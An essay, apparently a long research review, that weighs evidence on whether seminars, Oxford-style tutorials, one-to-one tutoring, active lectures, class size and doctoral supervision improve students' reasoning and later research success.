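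In a separate comparison, a marker graded 15 essays from the seminar and 44 from an introductory philosophy lecture course without knowing which course the students had taken. Both groups had done the same readings and written on the same topics. The seminar students scored higher for structure, accuracy and understanding, with an overall effect of d = 0.87. The interval was wide, from 0.26 to 1.48, because there were only 15 seminar essays.

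In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Learning to think like a philosopher while sharpening critical-thinking skills* (2015), Cullen compared the improvement to gaining about 15 IQ points. The later published effect would be closer to 11 points on that scale, and nobody tested whether the students' IQ had changed.

Selection could explain some of the gain. Students had to apply, and in one year 100 people wrote application essays for 15 places. For comparison, the researchers looked mainly for students who had wanted a place but didn't get one. This was sensible, and the two groups had similar academic records. But whoever read the application essays may have picked the students most likely to benefit, and the comparison students may have had less reason to try hard on a second test.

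The study also can't show which part of the course worked. The seminar students drew maps, argued with partners, received a lot of individual feedback and spent dozens of hours taking arguments apart, while the comparison students had no special training in these. To measure what the maps added, a study could compare students who map arguments with students who outline them in prose, giving both groups the same discussion and feedback. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and planned laboratory experiments comparing diagrams with prose. For now, the result supports the course as a whole, and a department that copied only the maps or only the discussion might see much less improvement.

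### Status, silence and clever objections

Not everyone who disagrees in a seminar will say so. In a 2013 study of groups solving maths problems, Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson found that people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer tended to keep it to themselves if they weren't confident. Those who do speak up may still fail to persuade the group. One of the French children's problems concerned a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. He makes €20, but many people think he makes €10. In 5 of the 13 groups where someone had solved this problem alone, the group still settled on a wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues suspect that the children who were right couldn't explain what was wrong with the obvious answer. A new graduate student who disagrees with a professor may have much the same difficulty.

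Silence also harms the person who keeps quiet. If Tom only listens, he is like the students in Cho and MacArthur's experiment who read the papers without commenting. Patchan and Schunn found that weaker reviewers gave more praise and stronger ones more criticism, so even when they comment, the students who most need practice at finding faults may get the least.

Alecia Carter and colleagues observed almost 250 academic seminars in ten countries for a 2018 study and found that women in the audience asked fewer questions than men, even after accounting for how many of each were present. The gap was larger when a man asked the first question.

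Seminars may also reward the wrong kind of contribution. Everyone can see within a minute that Karim's objection is clever. If another student had asked whether Ruth's view about total cost gave charities any reason to change what they ask of donors, nobody could have known that quickly whether the question was worth months of work. So students who want to impress the room will practise objections. The Oxford tutor who complained of "almost entirely destructive" teaching had noticed something similar. Competition may also make the discussion worse, since groups reason best when their members disagree but want the same thing, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*.

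The best-known attempt at reform is *guidelines for respectful, constructive, and inclusive philosophical discussion*, a list the philosopher David Chalmers compiled in 2014 with suggestions from colleagues. Chalmers asks people not to present objections as flat dismissals and not to press the same one until the speaker gives in. He says it is always fine to build on a speaker's project instead of attacking it, or to ask a question that may be unsophisticated. He wants the chair, not the speaker, to choose who talks, and to give priority to those who haven't spoken yet. He also suggests a break of a few minutes before questions, which would give Tom time to prepare one.

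Rutgers' philosophy department lists the guidelines in its *Norms of Professional Conduct*. The physicist Sean Carroll wrote on his blog Preposterous Universe that they are hard to object to, but that people routinely break many of them, even in discussions that seem civil. Good intentions may not be enough to change who speaks. Carter and colleagues had two departments change the time allowed for questions in the hope that more women would ask them, but it didn't work.

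Some of the rules could also make a seminar less useful for learning. Chalmers advises questioners to think twice before following up a third time, which is fair to others in the queue. But Ruth needed several rounds to get from the surgeon to the question of how much cost is too much, and a strict chair might have moved on before she got there.

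## Do tutorials and mentoring teach reasoning better than lectures?

They probably do, but nobody has directly tested this on the kind of judgement Ruth showed with the pond. Students who get discussion, realistic problems and individual guidance improve more on critical thinking tests than students in ordinary classes, and one-to-one tutoring beats ordinary class teaching in most subjects where researchers have compared the two. But no researcher seems to have randomly assigned students to Oxford-style tutorials or lectures and then compared their reasoning. The Princeton seminar on argument maps comes closest, but its students had competed for their places.

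### What a fair test would need

To find out whether tutorials help students more than lectures, a philosophy department would need to assign students to one or the other at random. The Learning and the Brain blog post *Thinking Critically About Critical Thinking* describes what can go wrong otherwise. Students on a college philosophy course improved by about one standard deviation, and the gain was just as large sixteen months later. But they had chosen to take a course called "Critical Thinking", and only a quarter of them came back for the last test. Those who did may have been the ones who gained the most from the course.

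The two groups would also have to work the same number of hours. If the tutorial students spent 14 hours on each essay, as at Oxford, and the lecture students read for two hours a week, the tutorial students might reason better because they had spent far more time thinking about philosophy. The lecture students would therefore need to write the same essays and get written comments on them.

The department would then need to test reasoning rather than recall. It could give every student an argument they had never seen, ask them to find the step most likely to fail, and have the answers marked by people who didn't know which course each student took. The argument shouldn't look much like the ones the tutors used. American Educator's *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (2020) points out that evaluations of thinking programmes tend to test students on the same sort of task they practised.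 When researchers have tried new tasks, they have found either no benefit or a modest one that soon faded.

People often fail to use what they know because they don't notice that it applies. American Educator describes a well-known experiment in which people read about an attack on a fortress and then tried to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The story contained the solution, but it didn't help them until someone mentioned that it might be useful. Then nearly everyone solved the problem. Similarly, Tom has Ruth's test written on a card but may not notice when to use it.

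Finally, the department would need about 175 students in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.3. It would also need several tutors and several lecturers, or it might only learn that one tutor was better than one lecturer.

### Dialogue, realistic problems and mentoring

In a 2015 meta-analysis, Philip Abrami and colleagues at Concordia University in Montreal pooled the most relevant evidence, from studies that compared students who were taught critical thinking with students who had less of this teaching or none. They began with 867 effect sizes and based their main results on the 341 that came from a standardised test and a proper comparison group. The average effect was g = 0.30. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average student who had the extra teaching above about 62 per cent of the comparison group. Results varied a lot, and in almost a quarter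 of the comparisons the students who had the extra teaching did worse.

The comparison groups usually received "traditional instruction", which some of the original studies barely described, so the 0.30 isn't strictly a comparison with lectures. The tests are also quite different from philosophy. In one of the most common, the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, people read short passages and judge, for example, whether a stated conclusion follows. Tom might do as well on this as Ruth, because he is given the step to examine.

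Abrami and colleagues then looked at what the more successful courses had in common. *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a summary for teachers by Clearing House Unterricht at the Technical University of Munich, lists the results. Courses that added only realistic problems had an average effect of 0.25, and those that added only dialogue averaged 0.23. Courses that added both averaged 0.32. Those that added mentoring as well averaged 0.57, which puts the average student above about 72 per cent of the comparison group.

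This result is limited evidence for tutorials, because "mentoring" covered almost any one-to-one help from someone with more expertise, including a fellow student or a supervisor at work. Coders rated how much of it each group received on a scale from 0 to 3. Ten hours of critical thinking lessons in a psychology class, with some individual consultations, scored 1. A programme that taught primary school children to discuss pictures scored 3, because it relied heavily on one-to-one exchanges with the teacher.

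The three courses that Abrami and colleagues chose as examples of the full combination don't much resemble an Oxford tutorial or research supervision either. In one, veterinary students on a distance course posted their ideas to an online bulletin board and got questions and comments from the instructor and each other (g = 0.53). In another, psychology undergraduates worked through decisions about their own lives with a teacher's guidance (g = 0.64). The largest effect (g = 1.13) came from a school history course in which pupils judged conflicting sources and acted out roles. The description of that course includes plenty of discussion but no individual mentoring.

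The 0.57 is based on only 19 effect sizes. The gap between 0.57 and 0.32 is barely statistically significant, and it comes from comparing different studies. Teachers who find time for individual guidance may also have smaller classes or prepare more carefully. When Abrami and colleagues looked at mentoring on its own, studies that added it for one group did not find reliably larger effects than studies that gave both groups the same amount. They had too few studies to estimate its effect without dialogue or realistic problems.

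They suggest that mentoring may make other methods work better while doing little by itself. That is plausible, since a tutor can't correct Tom's reasoning until he is reasoning about something. But 19 results are too few to show whether mentoring made the difference.

Some other results bear on how tutors should teach. The average effect was 0.41 for courses in which the teacher led small-group discussions and 0.38 for those in which the teacher asked more questions. Courses that immersed students in a subject without stating any principles of critical thinking averaged 0.23, while those that combined separate lessons on the principles with practice in a subject averaged 0.38. This difference was not statistically significant, but it fits Cosgrove's finding at Oxford that students seemed to learn the skills their tutors taught explicitly and not the rest.

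Longer courses did no better than short ones. Courses of up to two days had an average effect of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for courses longer than a semester. The difference may be due to chance, as only 13 results came from the shortest courses. It may also arise because short courses teach something narrow and test it immediately. Either way, the figures give little support to the idea that general reasoning improves steadily with more teaching.

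Newer research hasn't settled this. A later review of 45 university studies published between 2010 and 2023 found that researchers often defined critical thinking one way and tested it another. The reviewers had hoped to pool the results but couldn't, because too many studies lacked the necessary details.

### Does it matter who the tutor is?

If tutorials pass on an expert's tacit skill, students should learn more from a professor than from someone who took the course a year or two earlier. *Are Professors Worth It?* (Feld, Salamanca and Zölitz, 2018) tested this at a Dutch business school, where most teaching took place in tutorials of up to 16 students. Each course had twelve two-hour tutorials. The school assigned students to groups at random, apart from timetable clashes. Some groups had a full professor, while others had a student instructor hired mainly for good grades and knowledge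 of the course.

Students earned practically the same grades whether a professor or a student instructor taught their tutorials, and the data rule out a gap of even one per cent of a standard deviation. The professors' students rated their courses slightly higher but did no better in their next course from the same department. A single tutorial cost the school €190 in wages if a professor taught it and €56 if a student did.

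The school gave its professors little chance to use any special skill, though. Every group on a course had the same readings and exercises and followed the same plan. The instructor mainly guided the discussion and helped students who got stuck. Tom's tutor, by contrast, could change the next essay question on the spot. At the business school, even an instructor one standard deviation better than average raised grades by only about two per cent of a standard deviation. Since every student had tutorials, the study can't show whether tutorials were better than lectures.

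In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) found that students whose introductory calculus teacher had more than three years' experience did worse in calculus than those with a newer teacher, but did better in the later mathematics, physics and engineering courses that required it. They followed 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to classes of about 20 and gives every class in a course the same exam.

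Experience had a small effect, raising a student's marks in later courses by roughly 0.03 of a standard deviation. Carrell and West put the advantage at 0.66, but this is in units of how much teachers differ from one another, and a teacher one unit better than average raised students' later marks by only about 0.05 of a standard deviation. Students didn't seem to notice the benefit. The calculus teacher whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-highest student ratings and ranked seventh by students' calculus marks.

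All the teachers saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suspect that newer ones taught mainly what was on it while experienced ones taught the subject more broadly. They also consider less flattering explanations, such as that students who did badly in calculus might have worked harder afterwards to make up for the low mark.

The studies disagree about later courses, perhaps because teachers at the Academy had more freedom in how they taught. The later courses also differed. Those at the Academy depended on calculus, whereas the business school's "next course" was the next one that the same department offered, which might have used little of what students had just learned.

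Neither study tested judgement, and calculus problems have right answers. But the Academy's results show how a first exam could miss a benefit of tutorials. Tom and Ruth might get the same mark in an exam on Singer but very different marks a year later in a course where they had to think of their own objections. A department that tested students only at the end of term would miss Ruth's extra skill.

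### How much does one-to-one tutoring help?

The most famous claim about tutoring comes from the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. In 1984 he reported that the average tutored pupil did about two standard deviations better than the average pupil in an ordinary class of 30, and so better than about 98 per cent of that class. The "2 sigma problem" was his name for the challenge of finding a way to teach groups that worked as well. His evidence came mainly from two doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, who had taught children probability or map-making for about three weeks.

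Part of the gain came from mastery learning, in which the tutored children took regular tests and had to correct their mistakes before moving on. Ordinary classes of 30 that used mastery learning without tutors gained about one standard deviation. Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001), in *Learning from human tutoring*, also put the advantage of tutoring at about one standard deviation after accounting for mastery learning. The tutored children also had to get 90 per cent right before moving on, compared with 80 per cent in the mastery classes.

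Kurt VanLehn, who studies computer tutoring, reviewed a much larger set of experiments in 2011. Compared with no tutoring, human tutors had an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations, which is large but well short of 2. Computer programs that gave feedback and hints on each step of a problem did almost as well, at 0.76. In an example from LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, students who did their homework with human tutors outscored those who did it in the usual way by 1.31 standard deviations, and students who used a step-by-step computer tutor outscored that same comparison group by 1.01. The groups had only about 15 students each, and the difference between the human tutors and the computer was not statistically reliable.

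In physics experiments published in 2007, VanLehn and colleagues also found that students didn't always need a tutor. Some students talked with a human or computer tutor, while others read a text the researchers had written to cover the same material. When the material suited the students' level, the readers generally learned about as much as the tutored students. Tutoring had a clear advantage when beginners studied material written for more advanced students. Most philosophy students are in that position, because writers like Singer address other philosophers, not beginners like Tom.

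Schools have recently tried to provide tutoring on a large scale. Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan pooled 96 randomised trials in 2020 and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. In 2024, Matthew Kraft, Beth Schueler and Grace Falken analysed 265 trials and found that effects in those most relevant to large American programmes were a third to a half as large as in the full set, mainly because larger programmes had smaller effects. In Nashville, Kraft and two other colleagues found that a district-wide programme raised reading scores by 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations and had no effect on maths scores.

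These programmes mostly help children catch up in reading and arithmetic, so we can't infer much about teaching philosophy from their exact effects. But their results fell as they grew, which is relevant to expanding any mentoring scheme. The people running a small programme can choose tutors carefully and notice when sessions don't happen, which is harder with thousands of pupils.

### Who does the useful work in a tutorial?

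Human tutors do hardly better than computer programs. This may seem odd, because people tend to think that a good tutor works out what the student has misunderstood and finds the right explanation. Chi and colleagues doubted that this was why students learned, and they recorded tutoring sessions to find out what tutors did.

The tutors in their first study were 11 nursing and biology students who knew the subject but had never tutored. Each worked through an 86-sentence passage on blood circulation with one 13- or 14-year-old. The tutors could teach however they liked, and they mostly lectured. On average, a tutor made 327 explanatory statements in a session, while the student asked 14 questions. About a third of the time, the tutor started explaining right after a sentence, before the student had shown any sign of confusion.

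Students whose tutors explained more tended to do better on questions about basic facts, but not on questions that required deeper understanding. Learning was more closely related to what the students themselves said. Those who responded more to a tutor's hints, or reflected more on what they did and didn't understand, tended to learn more. These are correlations, and able students may simply have had more to say.

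In the second study, Chi and colleagues asked tutors to hold back the explanations and feedback that had taken most of their time, and to prompt the students instead. The students did most of the talking and learned about as much as students in the first study. They had longer and deeper exchanges with their tutors and went back to the text more often, though poor readers got less out of it. The two styles may still have differed in effectiveness, because a comparison with 11 students in each group would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about four times in five.

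Other evidence suggests that much of the benefit comes from what students do themselves. In an earlier experiment, Chi and colleagues had someone prompt students with questions as general as "What else does it mean to you?" while they read. These students understood the text better than others who read it twice without prompts. When VanLehn and colleagues studied two professional physics tutors, they found that the tutors' explanations were not associated with learning, but that students were more likely to learn a rule if they had made a mistake and realised it. Tutors also learn from tutoring. In a 1982 review of school programmes, the tutors improved in the subject they taught in 33 of 38 studies.

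Students also get more chances to do this work in a tutorial than in a class. Arthur Graesser and Natalie Person found in 1994 that a student being tutored asked about eight deep questions an hour. In a classroom, a student asked about one question of any kind every nine hours.

In 2024, Rose Wang and colleagues reported a much larger trial of a related idea, with about 900 tutors and 1,800 American schoolchildren. Half the tutors could get suggestions from an AI system during their sessions. Those tutors asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, and their pupils were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The suggestions may also have helped in other ways.

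A philosophy tutor's expertise still matters. The students in Chi's second study could look up the right answers in a well-written text when a prompt made them unsure. But if Tom's tutor had only kept asking him what else his sentence meant, he might have spent the whole hour defending a right to keep one's money. Tom did the reasoning himself, but only someone who had already seen the ambiguity would have thought to ask about the suit.

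### Lectures in which students do something

If students learn mainly from what they do, a lecturer might give them some of the benefit of tutorials without tutors. Scott Freeman and colleagues tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 225 studies of university science, engineering and mathematics. They compared ordinary lecturing with "active learning", which included anything from a few minutes of group problem-solving to whole courses taught as workshops. Students in the active classes scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on exams and similar tests, which puts the average student above about 68 per cent of a lecture class. About 22 per cent of students in active classes failed, compared with 34 per cent in lectures.

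Many of these studies didn't assign students at random, and a lecturer who redesigns a course may be unusually keen. But the result holds across many subjects and class sizes. Tutorials may well be better than fifty minutes of uninterrupted talk, but a department has cheaper ways to improve on that. For example, it could have 160 students stop halfway through a lecture on Singer, write down the weakest step in his argument and defend their choice to the person in the next seat. Given the result, a fair test of tutorials would compare them with lectures like this.

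Students' opinions are a poor guide to how much a teaching method helps them learn. In 2019, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned Harvard physics students to an active class or a polished lecture on the same material. Those in the active class learned more but felt they had learned less, probably because they had struggled more. This result and the Air Force Academy's ratings are reasons not to rely on surveys in which Oxford students say how much they value their tutorials.

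Students may learn more from an AI tutor than from even an active class. Greg Kestin and colleagues had 194 Harvard students learn one physics topic in an active class and another at home from an AI tutor, which took them one step at a time and avoided giving away full solutions. They reported in 2025 that students learned more than twice as much from the AI tutor, and in less time. The tutor used GPT-4, a model far weaker than today's. But students took the tests right after each lesson, on the physics they had just studied, so the results don't show whether they became better at reasoning about anything else.

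### What about smaller classes?

Tutorials might help simply because they have so few students. Giacomo De Giorgi, Michele Pellizzari and William Woolston reported in 2012 that adding 20 students to a class lowered the average grade by about 0.1 of a standard deviation at Bocconi University in Milan, which assigned students to classes at random. Oriana Bandiera, Valentino Larcinese and Imran Rasul compared the same students' results in classes ranging from fewer than 10 students to more than 200 at a British university. Class size affected results among the smallest classes and among the largest, but not over a wide range in between. In a 2017 experiment on online college courses, Eric Bettinger and colleagues found that adding about three students to a class of about 30 had no effect on grades.

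These results suggest that small reductions in class size don't help much, as you would expect if students learn from what they do. Students still sit and listen when a lecture shrinks from 140 people to 120, whereas they have to answer in a tutorial for two. None of these experiments randomly assigned some students to a class of 12 and others to meetings of one or two, so they don't test the change that matters most for tutorials.

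The table lists the main results, with effects in standard deviations.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Distance from philosophical judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrami and colleagues | Critical thinking teaching and ordinary teaching | 0.30 on average; 0.57 with dialogue, realistic problems and mentoring | Moderate: general reasoning, on standardised tests |
| Carrell and West | Experienced and newer calculus teachers | Worse in calculus, about 0.03 better in later courses | Far: mathematics and engineering, though with a delayed test |
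| Feld and colleagues | Professors and student instructors in tutorials | No difference as large as 0.01 | Far: business courses with a fixed plan |
| Chi and colleagues | Tutors who explained and tutors who prompted | About equal learning | Far: understanding a biology text |
| VanLehn | Human tutoring and no tutoring | 0.79 | Far: mostly science and mathematics |
| Freeman and colleagues | Active classes and lectures | 0.47 on exams and similar tests | Far: science, engineering and mathematics |
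| Bloom | Tutoring with mastery learning and ordinary classes | About 2 | Very far: three weeks of school lessons |
| De Giorgi and colleagues | Classes with 20 more students | About 0.1 lower grades | Very far: ordinary course grades |

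## Does a good supervisor make a better researcher?

Nobel laureates tend to think that a good supervisor makes a better researcher. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed 41 of the 56 laureates then living in the United States for *Scientific Elite* (1977). Those who had trained under an eminent scientist said that, more than facts, they had learned standards and taste, such as how good a piece of work has to be and which problems deserve the effort.

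Of the 92 American laureates, 48 had worked as students or assistants under another laureate. The physicist Ernest Rutherford trained 11 future winners. But this may be a selection effect, since able students look for eminent supervisors, and eminent supervisors can pick the ablest students. Zuckerman called this "bilateral associative selection". In *Social stratification in science*, Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg ask whether it was limited to the United States.

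The interviews can't show how much the masters' teaching contributed, because Zuckerman spoke only to laureates. Other students in the same laboratories may have picked up the same standards without winning the prize. She also found that laureates had gained one advantage after another during their careers, so a small early benefit, such as a good first job, could have grown into a large one.

### Mentors who looked the same on paper

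The best test would assign equally able students to supervisors at random, but few universities would risk their students' careers that way. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) instead compares mentors whom students could hardly have told apart. It combines records of who supervised whom with the publications of 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. The mentors in each group matched on 11 attributes, including field, university rank, research topics, papers, citations and number of students, but one of them later won a scientific prize.

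Ma and colleagues counted only those students of future prizewinners who had graduated before the prize, because these students chose their supervisors without knowing who would win. If students choose more or less at random between doctoral supervisors with equally good records, any later difference between the two sets of students should come from the supervisors.

In the raw data, these students were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize as the students of the matched mentors, and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. The ratio for prizes was 5.7 among those who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor won. Ma and colleagues then used a regression to adjust for the student's citations and coauthors, the mentor's number of students and several other factors. The ratio for prizes fell to 2.1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.5 to 2.9.

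The adjusted figure is safer to quote than the raw one. The regression compares students whose work was about equally well cited, and those with a future prizewinner as mentor still won about twice as many prizes. But if a good mentor helps a student do better research, the student's papers will probably get more citations, and the regression removes that part of the benefit.

Ma and colleagues checked whether the two groups of students had started out equally able. Almost the same share of each group got first jobs at universities of each rank. A sample of IQ scores from Mensa also showed no significant difference, but Mensa admits only people with very high scores, so its members would be unlikely to differ much. For about ten years after graduation, the students of future prizewinners had weaker records, averaging 28 citations a year against 37 for the other group, but they later overtook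 them.

### Was it tacit knowledge?

Ma and colleagues suggest that future prizewinners pass on tacit knowledge, such as how to select a problem, frame a question and present a result. In Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), Uzzi calls this knowledge the "special sauce" and says students pick up how their mentors come up with research questions. He thinks it is passed on most fully in person. But the study has no data on how often mentors and students met, and no measure of tacit knowledge. The explanation is plausible, given how much the laser builders learned from visiting one another, but other explanations fit the same figures.

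One alternative explanation is that prizewinners have useful contacts. A mentor who wins a prize can nominate former students for prizes, or mention their work to people who sit on committees. Counting only students who graduated before the prize doesn't rule this out, because those students could still win their own prizes after their mentor did. The figures for the National Academy of Sciences suggest that such help is possible. Students whose mentors belonged to the Academy had about 2.1 times the odds of being elected, compared with 1.4 times for students of future prizewinners. The Academy's members elect new members, so contacts may well have mattered, though members may also be better mentors.

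Contacts are less likely to explain the whole difference. Students of future prizewinners were also 1.8 times as likely to have a high citation impact, even though Ma and colleagues left out citations to papers written with the mentor. A famous mentor can draw attention to a student's other papers too, but a few friends on a committee are not enough to get a paper widely cited for decades.

The students may also have differed from the start. Ruth's two supervisors might look the same in a database, but she can go to their seminars, read their papers and ask their students. If she can tell that one of them has better ideas, she may already have some of the taste the supervisor is supposed to teach her. The matching can't correct for this, because nobody recorded what students noticed. The similar first jobs are some evidence against it, but hiring committees might have missed the difference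 too.

The ten-year delay also has more than one possible explanation. Uzzi thinks solid, uncontroversial work is easier to publish, while the value of more original work takes time to emerge. The delay could therefore reflect mentors teaching students to choose harder problems. But the students may have been bolder to begin with, or their work may have got more attention once their mentors had won prizes.

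### When the Nazis expelled the professors

In April 1933, the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the German civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934, universities had dismissed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors, about 18 per cent. These 41 had produced 47 per cent of the professors' published work, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin 5 of its 13, while Munich lost none of its 9.

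In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the dismissals to estimate how much a department's quality affected its doctoral students. He followed 690 people who received doctorates in mathematics in Germany between 1923 and 1938, some of whose careers lasted into the 1980s. He measured a professor's quality by adding up the citations that the professor's articles in leading journals from 1925 to 1932 received over the next 50 years, then dividing by eight. A professor with two articles, cited ten times and six times, would score (10 + 6) / 8 = 2. A department's quality was the average score of its professors.

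He compares how much student outcomes changed at different universities. Suppose the share of students who published their dissertation in a top journal fell by 20 percentage points at Göttingen after 1933, but by 5 points at universities that had lost no professors. The 5 points might be due to something that affected every university, such as Nazi policy or the Depression. The other 15 would be the effect of losing the professors. Göttingen had always attracted better students than most universities, but this doesn't distort the result, because he measures Göttingen's change against its own past.

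Waldinger found that raising faculty quality by one standard deviation increased a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, against an average of 24 per cent. The same increase raised the chance of later becoming a full professor by 10 points, against an average of 19 per cent, and lifetime citations by 6.3, against an average of about 11.

This is better evidence of cause than anything in the study of prizewinners. Students choosing departments in the 1920s could not have predicted which would lose their best mathematicians, and the government did not dismiss professors for having weak students. Waldinger has to assume that the affected departments would otherwise have changed in the same way as the rest, but he reports that their trends were similar before 1933. His results also held when he left out the Jewish students, whom the Nazis were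 persecuting too.

Some departments lost professors who were below their average, so their average quality rose. This helps to separate the effect of losing good professors from the disruption of losing any supervisor halfway through a thesis. In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of the local faculty did not affect how much other professors published. The loss hurt people who were still learning and had few contacts elsewhere. If good departments simply had better libraries or a livelier atmosphere, you might expect the professors who stayed to have suffered too.

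Waldinger measured whole departments, so his main figures don't show what a single supervisor adds. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), the students whose careers suffered most had been working under highly cited professors, which suggests that the supervisor mattered. But these students lost recommendations as well as teaching, because a famous mathematician who had fled to America could no longer recommend them for a job in Germany. This may account for part of the effect on who became a professor.

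The effect is still far larger than any gap between professors and student instructors at the Dutch business school, where both groups followed the same plan. A doctoral student in mathematics has no such plan, and someone has to judge whether a problem is worth three years of work.

### How many students can one person supervise?

If students learn taste from working closely with a supervisor, they should learn less of it when the supervisor has twenty other students. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, looked for signs of this among 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They measured success by how many students a mathematician went on to train. This is a plausible measure because mathematicians with more students also tended to publish more and were more likely to belong to the National Academy of Sciences.

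To work out what to expect by chance, the researchers made 1,000 scrambled versions of the mathematical family tree, in which people who had graduated in the same year swapped supervisors. Mathematicians whose supervisors trained fewer than three students in total went on to train 37 per cent more students than in the scrambled trees. Among mathematicians whose supervisors trained ten or more, those from the first third of the supervisor's career trained 29 per cent more students than expected, and those from the last third trained 31 per cent fewer.

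Busy supervisors may give each student less time as their careers go on, or ambitious students may prefer a rising young mathematician to a famous old one. Malmgren and colleagues mention both possibilities and can't choose between them. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in four fields, where students did worse if their mentor had many students or if they were among the mentor's later students.

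Large groups have advantages too. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, studied 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. They defined a student's group as everyone the student's mentor trained within five years either side of the student's graduation, and compared the largest quarter of groups with the smallest quarter. Students "survived" in academia if they trained at least one student of their own within 25 years. In the 1990s, the survival rate was 30 to 40 per cent lower for students from large groups, but those who survived had more citations and trained more students than survivors from small groups.

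The second result may mean that big groups are good at training people, or just that they are hard places for all but the strongest to stay. Suppose ten students join a big group and ten join small groups. Four from the big group stay in research, with 30 citations a year each, and six from the small groups stay, with 25 each. The big group looks better if we count only those who stayed. But if those who left have no citations, the average over everyone who joined is 12 for the big group and 15 for the small ones. In the real data, too, students from small groups had more citations on average once Xing and colleagues included those who had dropped out.

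Xing and colleagues think attention is the reason. In big groups, students who stayed had written more papers with their mentor during training than students who dropped out. In small groups there was no noticeable difference, perhaps because everyone got a share of the mentor's time. But mentors with too many students may also give their time to those who already look promising. The dropouts also include people who left for good jobs in industry, who may have learned just as much.

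Waldinger concluded that "big is beautiful" in doctoral supervision, according to Times Higher Education. This needn't conflict with the other studies, because a department with many strong mathematicians can give each student plenty of attention as long as the students don't all want the same supervisor.

### Moving away from the mentor

Ma and colleagues found that students did best if they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. This supports the idea that mentors pass on tacit knowledge, because a student can take a sense of which problems matter to a new subject. If students of future prizewinners succeeded only because they inherited a fashionable topic, those who stayed closest to it should have done best.

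Yet career length may explain some of this pattern. Suppose two students each write four papers with their mentor. One then leaves research, so the mentor is a coauthor on all of her papers. The other writes 96 more without the mentor, who is then a coauthor on only 4 per cent of hers. The second is far more likely to win a prize, but not because she avoided writing with her mentor. Long careers also give people more time to change topics. Ma and colleagues adjusted for citations and coauthors, which may remove part of the problem, but they measured the share of papers written with the mentor over the whole career.

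In *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (September 2026), Zeng, Bu and colleagues reduce the problem by looking at training and later work separately. For 239,931 pairs of mentors and students in the biosciences, they counted papers in a set of highly cited journals during training and afterwards. Students who published in these journals during training had written a larger share of their papers with their mentor, by about half a standard deviation, and had slightly more fellow students than students who did not.

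After training, the link reversed but was weak. A student whose mentor had coauthored 60 per cent of her early papers, rather than 50 per cent, was about a tenth of a percentage point less likely to publish in one of these journals in the next five years. Among students who did publish there, the same difference went with about 4 per cent fewer papers a year. Over 20 years, the difference in the chance of publishing was too small to distinguish from zero. A mentor's name and help may get a student into good journals without teaching her to publish there independently. But students who relied heavily on their mentor may also have been weaker, or may have worked in fields where everybody publishes with the head of the laboratory. Zeng and colleagues warn against using their results to recommend less collaboration or smaller groups.

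They also found that an early break from the mentor's work and collaborators isn't obviously a good idea. Students who kept more of their old topics and coauthors in the first three years after training tended to publish more in these journals in the following years. The benefit of keeping coauthors was steadier, while keeping the same topics looked less helpful over longer periods. Perhaps it is best to start with familiar topics and coauthors and move away from them gradually.

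Xing and colleagues found that students who wrote more papers with their mentor during training did better later, so working with the mentor can't be bad in itself. They counted joint papers, whereas the other two studies used the share of a student's papers that were joint, and a student who writes many papers with her mentor can still write many without him.

Having a second supervisor is another way for a student to avoid becoming a copy of the first supervisor. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied 95,502 scientists, mostly mathematicians, and found that those with more than one doctoral supervisor later trained more students. Scientists whose supervisors came from very different backgrounds were more likely to train many students, but also more likely to train none. Wuestman and colleagues suggest that combining unrelated expertise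 often fails but sometimes produces something really new. A philosophy student with one supervisor in ethics and another in economics might spend two years trying to satisfy both, or might find a new question about famine relief.

### Who does the daily teaching?

Prizes, jobs and citations all depend on things besides skill. Feldon, Litson and colleagues measured skill more directly in *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development* (2019). They recruited 336 biology students who started doctorates at 53 American universities in 2014. Each year, the students submitted a piece of research writing they had done alone. Two raters, who didn't know whose work it was, scored it on 12 skills, such as forming a testable hypothesis, choosing controls, drawing conclusions from results and thinking of other explanations.

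Only about a third of the students improved steadily over the four years, and about half stayed level or got slightly worse. Feldon and colleagues also asked the students which people in their laboratory took part in activities such as discussing new ideas and designing experiments, then tested which answers predicted improvement.

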